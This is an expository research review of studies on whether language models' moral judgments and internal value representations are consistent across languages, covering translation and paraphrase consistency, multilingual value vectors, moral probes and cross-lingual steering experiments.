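Repeating an identical prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers. A translation also changes the wording, so it is fairer to compare it with a paraphrase in the same language.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) applied the same measure to paraphrases and translations, which makes that comparison possible. They used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For multiple-choice questions, they read the probability of each option from the model instead of sampling a single answer, which removes the sampling noise described above. They then measured how much the probabilities differed across versions of a question. The score is 0 if the probabilities never change, and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between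 two options.

Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across both paraphrases and translations. They were about as consistent as people across paraphrases and across related questions on the same topic. For related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for the human participants. The participants answered only in English, partly because bilingual people were hard to find, so there is no human baseline for translation.

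Consistency depended heavily on the topic. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. A paraphrase baseline therefore has to come from the same items as the translations. If researchers took it from easy questions but compared languages on euthanasia, they would mistake ordinary instability for an effect of language.

A question's format can change a model's answer even when the wording stays the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five large models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. The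 models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the shifts.

Moore and colleagues call large models relatively consistent, while Khan and colleagues call them unreliable. The two findings are compatible, because the studies changed different things and set different standards. A model can support women's rights however the question is worded, and its answers can still shift on a four-point scale by more than the modest differences between countries. Studies that claim a model answers more like Japanese people when asked in Japanese have to meet the stricter standard, which requires shifts from rewording to be smaller than those differences.

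Forced choices may also exaggerate the differences between languages. Khan and colleagues re-examined earlier work that had asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The main findings of that work did not replicate when indifference was an allowed answer. Jin and colleagues' trolley problems also required a choice, so some of the variation between languages there may come from the effect of wording on a model with no real preference.

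### Why averages can hide changes

Some studies compare only how often a model condemns acts in each language, but equal rates can hide disagreement, just as equal accuracy scores can. Suppose a model condemns 40 of 100 acts in English and 40 in Arabic. All 100 verdicts could match, or as many as 80 could differ if no act is condemned in both languages. If the verdicts in the two languages were independent, about 48 would differ (2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48).

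A measure called Cohen's kappa takes this into account. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from unrelated verdicts. If 24 of the 100 verdicts differ, kappa is 1 − 0.24/0.48 = 0.5, about halfway between unrelated and identical judgments. Kappa shows whether verdicts in two languages agree more often than their overall rates alone would produce, while the repeat test shows whether the model's verdicts differ more across languages than within one.

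### Weak command of a language

If differences between languages come from poor comprehension, they should shrink as models grow and as languages become better represented in the training text. The evidence for this is mixed. Scores from Farid and colleagues for the smallest and largest members of two model families show how uneven the effect of size is:

| Model | Hindi, justice part of ETHICS | Hindi, UniMoral | Arabic, UniMoral |
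|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The larger Qwen model is far better than the smaller one at Hindi justice questions but no better on Hindi dilemmas from UniMoral. The larger Gemma model does worse than the smaller one on the UniMoral dilemmas in both Arabic and Hindi. Official language support does not reliably predict performance either, since Qwen and Gemma both officially support Arabic and Hindi.

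As with the low Hindi averages on UniMoral, some of these numbers may reflect fixed or unreadable answers. The score 0.13 appears four times in the Arabic and Hindi results on UniMoral, from three models. A model that gave the same answer to every dilemma would score 0.13 if that answer were right 29% of the time. OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, scored 0.90 in Hindi on the duty-based part of ETHICS, better than its 0.81 in English, but only 0.13 in Hindi on UniMoral. Neither a good command of Hindi nor a distinctive Hindi morality would produce both Hindi results.

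Research on factual knowledge also suggests that size alone won't close the gaps. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 12 languages on facts that Wikipedia covered in only one of them, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 knew more of the facts. But the share of known facts that they could also produce in another language levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a fivefold increase in size added only about seven percentage points.

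Gemini 2.0 Flash evidently had more trouble recalling facts in another language than understanding the questions. It answered correctly in both the original and the second language in 34.5% of cases, and this rose to 94.3% when Goldman and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia text in the prompt. A dilemma that depends on a local custom could cause the same trouble for a model that reads the language well.

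Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, argue from earlier research that model growth has moved inconsistency to new tasks instead of reducing it. In their own factual tests, answers also varied significantly more between runs in lower-resource languages. Weak command of a language can therefore look like random variation. Researchers who measure random variation only in English will underestimate it in Hindi and attribute too much of the difference between the two languages to moral outlook.

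### Telling a misunderstanding from a different view

Farid and colleagues give the example of someone who has stopped exercising with a personal trainer because the trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. When asked whether that was a reasonable explanation, the model answered yes in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and no in Arabic, and its Hindi answer was unreadable.

The Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That is a reason for stopping, which contradicts the verdict. A count of verdicts would still record a moral disagreement between Arabic and the other four languages. The Russian answer gave the expected verdict for a doubtful reason, that the break might be a sign the trainer was ineffective. Misreadings can therefore produce matching verdicts as well as conflicting ones.

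A real difference in moral outlook should survive rewording and be concentrated in the cases where the two outlooks are expected to conflict. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested the second prediction in nine languages. It used 15 stories in which the right action could depend on how well a society's institutions work, and nine control stories in which institutions should make no difference. Ratings varied between languages about as much in the control stories as in the others. This is consistent with a general cause such as noise or uneven comprehension, although 24 stories are too few to rule out a small cultural effect.

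Even if a model's judgments differ between languages in a consistent direction, the cause may be weak command of a language. A model that misunderstands "Was this wrong?" may default to "no", a bias that Huang and colleagues measured, and so appear more lenient in the languages it understands least.

### What a sound test must include

A sound test would use at least two independent translations of each story. Native speakers should check whether each translation has the correct meaning and rate how serious the act sounds in it. They should also write the moral questions directly in their own language, wording each question in two opposite ways and listing the answer options in both orders.

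The researchers would then repeat every prompt and paraphrase it in every language. Ten repeats are too few to draw conclusions about a single story. If the true probabilities of condemnation are 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Chinese, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.2 with ten repeats per language, as large as the difference. With 100 repeats it falls to about 0.06. A study of average effects needs fewer repeats if it has many stories.

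Each story also needs a few factual questions in the same language, such as who broke the promise and who was harmed. Researchers could then compare verdicts on the stories where the model answered these questions correctly in both languages, and report refusals and unreadable answers separately. For the stories they compare, they should publish the probability of each verdict in each language, and how much the verdicts differ between languages and within each one.

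## Do models represent moral concepts in a form shared across languages?

Models share moral representations across languages to a considerable extent, at least for languages common in their training data. In the middle layers, the direction in the model's activations that separates right acts from wrong ones is much the same for English text as for French. It is less certain that the shared part is a concept of morality. It could be a broader distinction between good and bad, and some of the similarity may come from testing models on datasets translated from English.

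### The shared middle layers and the place of English

Wu and colleagues took the term "semantic hub" from neuroscience, where it refers to a brain region that, on one theory, combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. For language models, the hypothesis is that early layers convert the input into a common format, middle layers work in that format, and late layers convert the result into words of the required language. Translations have similar representations in the middle layers, which fits this hypothesis. They also found that "5+3" and "five plus three" have similar representations, as do images and their captions in models that process both, so the common format is not limited to languages.

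Llama-3's middle layers lean towards English words, but those of BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mixture of languages, do not. When Wu and colleagues converted BLOOM's middle hidden states into words, they mostly got symbols with no clear meaning, yet the hidden states for translations were still closer together than those for unrelated sentences. A shared format therefore doesn't have to resemble any particular language. The conversion can also exaggerate the role of English, because it expresses every hidden state as some word in the vocabulary, even if the state is neutral between languages.

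Anthropic's researchers traced the process in more detail in a 2025 study published on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for "small" and for "opposite" activated features for "large", while separate features represented the language. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were among the most influential in all three, so the model did not handle even this simple task identically across languages.

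The shared features for "large" were connected more strongly to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which depended more on extra features specific to their language. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output. This is a weaker claim than that the model translates everything into English before processing it.

To see whether sharing was common, they measured the overlap between features that fired on a paragraph and on its translation:

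overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in either text

Overlap is the number of features that two translations of a paragraph both activate, divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If each translation activates 1,000 features and they share 600, the overlap is 600/1,400, or 0.43. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, translations overlapped most in the middle layers. This overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most clearly for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where a shared alphabet can't explain it.

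How much a model shares across languages also depends on how much text it has read. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds a richer understanding of the content as it reads. They present the result as preliminary. If it holds, tests on single short sentences will underestimate how much a model shares across languages, and most research on moral representations uses short sentences.

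### Early work on a moral direction

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) made the first detailed comparison of moral representations across languages, using models that are now mainly of historical interest. It compared XLM-R, a multilingual model that turns text into numbers but does not write answers, with separate models for English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese.

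Their method, MoralDirection, came from earlier work on English by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Put a set of good and bad verbs into ten question templates, such as "Should I [verb]?"
2. Turn each question into a list of numbers and average the ten lists for each verb.
3. Find the direction along which the verbs differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. Only the verb changes within a template, so this direction should mainly separate good acts from bad ones.
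4. Score any new phrase by its position along that direction, scaled so that the original verbs fall between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good).

Hämmerl and colleagues translated the verbs and questions into each language, and correlated the resulting scores with human ratings from the original study. Their first attempt, which averaged the numbers for all the tokens in a sentence, mostly failed. They then trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which gives better representations of whole sentences, and the correlations rose sharply:

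| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, average of tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate model for each language, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores also agreed across languages, but this is poor evidence of a shared representation, because separate models agreed about as closely. Within XLM-R, the correlation between scores in two languages averages 0.89 over the ten possible pairs. Between the separate models, which have no parameters in common, it averages 0.90, although they had all received sentence training on translations of the same dataset.

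Some results suggest that the languages affected one another inside XLM-R. German and English scores correlated at 0.95 in XLM-R but at 0.89 between the separate models, which may reflect interference from English. Czech and Arabic scores correlated less in XLM-R (0.78) than between the separate models (0.89). Of the languages studied, these two had the least text in XLM-R's training data.

Sharing one network also caused mistakes. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. The German-only model scored it −0.61. Other errors were unrelated to mixing languages. The English-only model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, apparently because of the words "like you". The models also handled negation poorly, so Hämmerl and colleagues had to remove "not" and "never" from some statements when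 they applied the method to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A direction can therefore track human ratings of single verbs largely because of the verbs themselves.

Hämmerl and colleagues also tested an existing version of XLM-R that had been trained to represent a text and its translation almost identically. Its scores in different languages agreed with each other more closely than any model's scores agreed with people's. The researchers consider this similarity artificial because the training had more or less removed any cultural differences.

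### Value vectors in 16 languages

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of moral concepts inside models that generate text. It covers seven values, 16 languages and three model families. About 90% of LLaMA2's training text was English. Qwen's was mainly English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ's was more evenly mixed, with 30% English.

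The seven values are commonsense morality, deontology (acting from duty), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They are not all moral in the same sense. The commonsense examples contrast right and wrong conduct, but a utilitarianism example contrasts getting free milkshakes with buying a large shake, where the only question is which is more pleasant. The toxicity examples contrast ordinary text with abuse.

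Xu and colleagues began with pairs of English texts, one upholding a value and the other violating it, and used Google Translate to produce versions in the other 15 languages. They fed each text to a model and recorded the hidden state at its last token. The value vector for a language is the average difference within the pairs:

v = (1/N) × [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, h⁺ is the hidden state for the text that upholds the value, and h⁻ is the one for the text that violates it. Subtracting removes much of what the two texts share, such as their language and setting. Averaging then reduces the effect of details specific to one pair. Each layer has its own vector.

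To test a vector, they applied it to new pairs. It sorts a pair correctly when

v · (h⁺ − h⁻) > 0,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The share of correct pairs is the recognition accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. This is easier than judging an act on its own, since the test requires only that the better text score higher than the worse one. Xu and colleagues also report accuracy at whichever layer did best on the test pairs, which makes the figures slightly flattering.

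Accuracy was high in languages with plenty of training text and lower in those with little. These are the percentages for the largest BLOOMZ model, using a vector from the same language each time:

| Value | English | Spanish | Tamil | Swahili | Chichewa | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training text | 30% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.00007% | none listed |
| Commonsense morality | 91.7 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 73.9 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
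| Deontology | 91.5 | 92.0 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 | 64.1 |
| Utilitarianism | 76.9 | 74.7 | 69.3 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 55.1 |
| Fairness | 75.9 | 74.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 65.4 | 57.2 |
| Truthfulness | 84.1 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| Toxicity | 91.8 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 70.6 |

The Finnish column is a useful check because BLOOMZ's listed training languages don't include Finnish. Accuracy is close to guessing for commonsense morality, as one would expect from a model that can't follow the text, but it is about 71% for toxicity and 94.2% for harmfulness, which the table leaves out. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge carries over from other languages. Another possibility is that the harmless and harmful texts differ in form. In the paper's harmfulness example, the harmless text is a question about customer segments and the harmful one is a command to write a script. A vector could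 separate many such pairs by form while encoding little about harm. The commonsense and deontology results are therefore better evidence of moral concepts than the near-perfect harmfulness scores.

High accuracy in two languages doesn't show that the model uses the same concept in both. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the vectors directly, using cosine similarity. They also compared vectors for different values, to find out how much similarity to expect anyway:

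| Model | Same value, English and French | Different values, both in English | Different values, English and French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-chat 7B | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| BLOOMZ 7B1 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

A value's vector barely changes from English to French but differs greatly from the vectors for other values. This is the study's strongest evidence for shared concepts, though it concerns two closely connected languages. In the table, vectors for different values already have a cosine of about 0.5, so zero is the wrong baseline, even though two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.5 between the English and Swahili vectors for fairness would therefore be far above chance but no higher than the usual similarity between fairness and some other value.

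Both accuracy and similarity across languages peaked in the middle layers, as in the general studies of shared meaning. The late layers could still change the answer.

Similarity also depended on the training mixture. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the English vectors were relatively separate, though their cosine with French was still 0.95, and those of the other languages were more alike. In BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least training text, Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, had the vectors least similar to those of other languages. Catalan made up only 1.1% of the training text, but its vectors were fairly consistent with those of languages with more text.

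The training mixture is a more likely explanation than translation for why English stands apart in LLaMA2. English was the only language whose texts had not gone through Google Translate, but BLOOMZ received the same texts, and its English vectors were similar to those of the other well-represented languages. The separation in LLaMA2 is still a little surprising, because Llama models are the ones whose middle-layer states tend to be close to English words. The two findings are compatible, though, because a Chinese sentence can produce a state close to an English word even if the difference between right and wrong does not run in exactly the same direction in the two languages.

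Related languages had more similar vectors. In BLOOMZ, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the same family, were very consistent with each other despite their distance from the other languages, and so were Swahili and Chichewa. After Xu and colleagues allowed for differences in the amount of training text, the correlation between vector similarity and family relationship was 0.77 in the smallest LLaMA2 model and 0.36 in the largest BLOOMZ. The vectors probably contain some linguistic form as well as the value, since grammar and ancestry should matter little otherwise. However, related languages often belong to neighbouring cultures, which may also explain some of the similarity.

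### What transfer proves

In their last probing test, Xu and colleagues used a vector from one language to sort pairs in another. This transfer can succeed even when the two languages represent a value quite differently.

Suppose that hidden states have only two dimensions. The English value vector is (1, 0), and every Hindi pair differs by (0.3, 0.95). Then

(1, 0) · (0.3, 0.95) = 0.3,

which is above zero, so the English vector sorts every Hindi pair correctly. But the length of (0.3, 0.95) is almost exactly 1, so the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.3. Most of what separates right from wrong in Hindi lies along the second dimension, which the English vector ignores. Perfect transfer shows that the representations overlap, and leaves open how much of the Hindi distinction is missing from the English one.

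In practice the pairs vary. If the Hindi differences scatter around (0.3, 0.95) with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, the English vector sorts about 84% of the pairs correctly, while a Hindi vector sorts nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues count transfer as successful only if the foreign vector does at least as well as the native one, so they would record this case as a failure, although 84% is far above chance. A failure by this strict standard therefore doesn't mean that the languages share nothing.

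By this standard, transfer in LLaMA2 went mostly from English and other better-represented languages to those with less text. Xu and colleagues compared eight languages that appear in the training text of both LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ. On English text, none of the other seven languages' vectors matched the English one at any of LLaMA2's three sizes, while all seven did in the largest BLOOMZ model. Across all eight target languages, transfer succeeded in 71% of cases in that model, compared with 30% in the smallest LLaMA2. Transfer was more balanced in BLOOMZ, but it still tended to go one way for languages with extremely little text.

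A one-way pattern can arise simply because a language's accuracy is easier to match when it is low. Xu and colleagues found that this wasn't the whole explanation. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the source language had the higher accuracy but its vector still failed to match the target language's own vector in 22.7% of all ordered pairs of languages. Transfer succeeded from the stronger language in 27.3% of pairs and from the weaker one in 3.0%.

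Larger models generally transferred better, but their vectors did not become steadily more similar with size. This makes sense if the vectors need only partly overlap for transfer to work. None of these tests shows whether a model relies on the overlap when it answers, so Xu and colleagues also tried steering models with the vectors.

### Embedding the answers instead

A different approach is to look for values in what models write. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniVaR, which represents the values in a model's answers as a list of numbers, and used it to map the values of 15 models in 25 languages.

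*CALM* (2026), a paper on culturally aware language models, describes UniVaR as a method that learns from answers to questions about culturally sensitive matters. Its contrastive training pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. The answers are first translated into a common language so that the system can't simply group them by vocabulary or script.

UniVaR works from outputs, so it can compare models with quite different designs. But it can't show whether two languages share an internal concept, since unrelated processes can produce similar answers. Distances on its map may also reflect translation, which can change the tone of an answer. In tests reported in *CALM*, classifiers using UniVaR's representations identified the value expressed in a text only 16% to 22% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the type of classifier. UniVaR may be better at showing broad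 similarities between sets of answers than at identifying a particular value.

### Moral geometry in English

Research from 2026 has mapped moral representations in much more detail, but only in English. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu and colleagues computed vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) in 14 models by comparing about 200 short scenarios per foundation with breaches of ordinary social norms. They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

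All five vectors separated the relevant posts in all seven base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The separation was sometimes slight, with the lowest score just above 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Assistant training strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1 8B and weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Much of this training may be in English, so a multilingual comparison would have to check whether it changes the vectors in other languages by the same amount.

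Orion Reblitz-Richardson examined how the moral foundations relate to one another in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, to tell moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six directions for non-moral contrasts such as tense and topic.

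Reblitz-Richardson got an average cosine of 0.22 from the weights of trained probes, well below the 0.5 that Xu and colleagues found between different values. Much of the gap may come from the method, since Reblitz-Richardson got 0.41 from differences between averages, which is closer to how Xu and colleagues built their vectors. Cosines from studies that use different methods aren't directly comparable.

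The overlap appeared early in training, peaked within about 5,000 steps, and then declined slowly. On average, the directions for two moral foundations, such as care and authority, explained only about 12% of the direction for a dilemma between them, although this was 2.7 times as much as unrelated foundations explained.

Nobody has yet shown that this arrangement is the same in other languages. Xu and colleagues found that the vector for a single value can be similar in two languages, but none of their seven values was loyalty, authority or purity. A model might represent care in the same way in English and Hindi and still place purity closer to care in one language than in the other. To test this, researchers would have to calculate the cosine between each pair of foundations in each language and compare the results. They would also need to repeat this with different samples of text, because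 Reblitz-Richardson's directions came from only 32 pairs per foundation and were not fully stable in the early layers.

### Morality, sentiment or harmful words?

Like any probe, a value vector may detect something other than right and wrong, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral contrasts included sentiment, but the study did not test a full set of emotionally charged topics. The common element in the six moral directions could therefore be emotional intensity.

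Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated this problem most thoroughly, in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of English phrases that differ in only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs had the same form but involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended category, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers then showed the phrases to 14 models, with and without the word "morally" at the end.

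They looked for attention heads that affected the model's judgment. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. To measure how much each head contributed to the difference in the answer, they copied its output from one version of a phrase into the other. In each model, the ten most important heads for moral judgments were about as important for the other kinds. With the word "morally", these heads' share of the effect was the same for moral and non-moral standards. Without it, their share for moral pairs was 0.90 times their share for the others. Removing these heads weakened the models' preference for the better act by a fifth to a quarter in both cases.

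Many features that seemed moral were only detecting the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a phrase about right and wrong. Without the word, they barely responded even to moral phrases.

However, the models represented morality as a separate category. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model chose the same standard as the human raters for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier could also tell which of two similar acts endangered someone else, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt rather than your own, in 90% of pairs. But this information had little influence on the judgment. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carried it reduced the preference for the better moral act by 2% to 11%, and had less effect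 or none on the other pairs.

A vector that separates right from wrong measures something different from one that separates moral from non-moral matters. Xu and colleagues' commonsense vectors are of the first kind. In Liga and colleagues' models, a right-against-wrong vector built from moral pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with one built from pairs about manners, prudence and the other standards. Such a vector could transfer perfectly from English to Spanish because the model has the same general way of evaluating conduct in both languages.

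In Xu and colleagues' data, the vectors for different values had low similarity, which is evidence that a single good–bad direction doesn't explain everything. If the vectors captured only sentiment, those for truthfulness and fairness should have been nearly as similar as the English and French vectors for the same value. But each value's data came from a different dataset, with its own topics and style, so the vectors could be partly specific to the datasets.

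Liga and colleagues' phrases would make a better multilingual test because their moral and non-moral pairs have the same form. Researchers could compute one vector from moral pairs and another from pairs about manners or prudence, then test both on moral pairs in Hindi. If both worked equally well, the transfer would be evidence that the languages share a representation of evaluation in general. The seatbelt pairs, which barely differ in vocabulary, could test whether the moral category itself transfers between languages.

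### The effect of translated datasets

All the texts in Xu and colleagues' tests were first written in English. The English and French versions of a value vector are averages over the same stories, with the same characters, topics and accidental patterns. If the wrongdoer in the English pairs often acts at work while the better person acts at home, the French pairs will have the same imbalance, and the two vectors will look alike partly for that reason. Testing them on held-out pairs doesn't solve the problem when those pairs come from the same dataset.

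The translated pairs also keep the labels from the English originals. If Swahili speakers would reverse some of those labels, the test can't detect it, and a model that represented their view correctly would score lower. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to transfer may reflect a difference in values, but they leave cultural differences to later work.

They argue that translation noise is unlikely to alter their main patterns, because it affects all the languages. This argument is reasonable for comparisons between models, such as the different position of English in LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ. It is weaker for the overall similarity of the concepts, because material common to every translation can raise all the cosines. Poor translation can also lower them. If a translation system loses the moral point of a Chichewa sentence, the resulting vector will be less similar to the English one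 even if the model represents the concept the same way in both languages.

Texts written independently in each language would provide a stronger test. Researchers could train a vector on the English ETHICS dataset and test it on the Chinese-origin items in CMoralEval. They would need pairs of items similar in length and style, and would need English-speaking and Chinese readers to judge the same items. If the vector transferred successfully on items where the readers agreed, translated copies of the same stories could not explain the result. On items where the readers disagreed, the researchers could check whether the vector's classifications matched the judgments of the English-speaking readers or the Chinese readers.

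## Does a change made through one language alter moral behaviour in the others?

A change made through one language often alters moral behaviour in others, although the effect is uneven. Training on English text alone has made models produce less abusive text in Chinese and Spanish, and vectors computed from Chinese dilemmas have shifted models' moral choices in five other languages. The evidence is much better for toxic language than for moral verdicts, for which it comes largely from one September 2026 study.

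### Why intervention is stronger evidence than probing

A probe can find a distinction in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions. Kind and cruel acts differ only in the first, and only the second affects how likely the model is to answer "wrong". A probe will separate the acts perfectly, but changing the first dimension won't change the model's answers.

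In a simplified linear model, the leaning is u · h, where the vector u describes how the model turns its hidden state into an answer. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the value vector and α is the strength of the push. The leaning therefore changes by

α (u · v).

A vector from Chinese text can change Russian answers only if it overlaps with the u the model uses when answering in Russian. Probing provides no information about u.

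Steering results can also mislead. Any vector that overlaps with u will change the answers, including one that merely makes the model more agreeable or more likely to pick the first option. Careful researchers therefore compare the value vector with others of the same length, such as a random vector or one for a different value. Successful steering shows only that the vector can influence the model. To find out whether the model normally relies on that direction, researchers have to suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes.

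In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer still called it an open question whether a moral steering vector from English text would work in another language. They rewrote English dilemmas so that, for instance, the hostages in a kidnapping were the decision-maker's own family. Changes like this made most of the 22 models they tested more willing to break a moral rule. They then computed a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B by averaging the differences between its hidden states for the rewritten and original versions. Adding the vector made the model respond more strongly to family ties, and subtracting it weakened or removed that response.

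### The C-Voices experiment

Six months later, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tried such a transfer from Chinese, using a dataset they call C-Voices. It covers 12 "Chinese Social Values":

- national: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony
- societal: freedom, equality, justice, rule of law
- personal: patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness

These are also the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes. A high score therefore shows support for an official list, which may differ from what Chinese speakers believe.

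The team chose competing values for each value, partly using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of which human values tend to conflict. They drew 200 topics per value from reports in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas in Chinese, each with an option A that upholds the value and an option B that sacrifices it. Two annotators read all 19,200 dilemmas, and the team kept the 14,400 that both approved. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, each proofread by a reviewer for that language, brought the total to 86,400.

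Yuemei Xu and colleagues tested four models with two measures. The support rate is the probability that a model picks option A over option B. For the Likert score, the model sees only option A and rates from 0 to 4 how closely that option resembles its own choice. The published Likert scores appear to be percentages of the maximum.

In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow tourist resorts that would bring growth but could damage wildlife habitats. Option A, which represents freedom, is to allow the resorts because local governments should choose their own path. Mistral-7B rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese was based on the priority of nature, and its explanation in Russian on the value of local autonomy. The team picked this example to show the effect of language, so it is more extreme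 than most.

The averages over all 12 values also differ between languages, mainly in Mistral-7B. The table gives Likert scores before steering, with the change after steering in brackets:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.02 (+5.56) | 93.69 (+3.21) | 90.18 (+5.95) | 89.56 (+6.66) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.03 (+2.44) | 88.97 (+1.82) | 91.78 (+0.34) | 87.34 (+0.44) |
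| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.53 (+4.47) | 88.52 (+4.06) | 87.02 (+5.49) | 81.69 (+18.12) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.55 (+19.85) | 88.06 (+3.50) | 79.55 (+10.21) | 91.36 (+1.82) |

Before steering, Mistral-7B scored 28 points lower in Chinese than in Russian. The test set has 2,400 dilemmas per language, so chance can't explain the gap. The model might be weak in Chinese, or it might tend to give higher ratings in Russian, which could affect the score because the model isn't also asked to rate the opposite option on the Likert scale.

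Qwen3-8B varied much less across languages. Its Likert scores lie within five points of each other and its support rates within one, from 61.72 in Japanese to 62.71 in English. The paper labels the table of support rates as Likert scores, but the table's average gains match the support-rate gains in the text. The two measures also gave quite different results. In Chinese, Qwen3-8B rated option A at 89% of the maximum when it saw that option alone, but chose it with a probability of only 63% when option B was available.

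To steer the models, the team computed a vector for each value from the other 12,000 dilemmas, scaled it to a length of 1, and added it in the half of the layers where the average hidden states for the two kinds of option were furthest apart. They applied the steering only when the hidden state's cosine similarity with the vector was above 0.1.

Steering raised Likert scores for all four models in all four languages, by an average of 5.87 points. Low starting scores rose the most, partly because a score that starts at 93 has little room to rise. Mistral-7B therefore became more consistent across languages, and its gap between Chinese and Russian shrank from 28 points to 10.

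Llama's Russian figures may contain an error. The paper reports that a rival steering method raised the same starting score by 24.69 points, to 106.38, which is impossible if the maximum is 100.

To test transfer, Yuemei Xu and colleagues took vectors derived only from Chinese dilemmas and applied them in five other languages, adding French and Vietnamese translations of the test dilemmas. They report that Likert scores rose in all five. They conclude that the languages partly share their representations of these values, and successful transfer can show no more than that. The gate could also hide differences between languages. If hidden states in one language rarely align with the Chinese vector, the gate will often turn the steering off, so a small gain in that language would not show how the model responds when the vector is applied.

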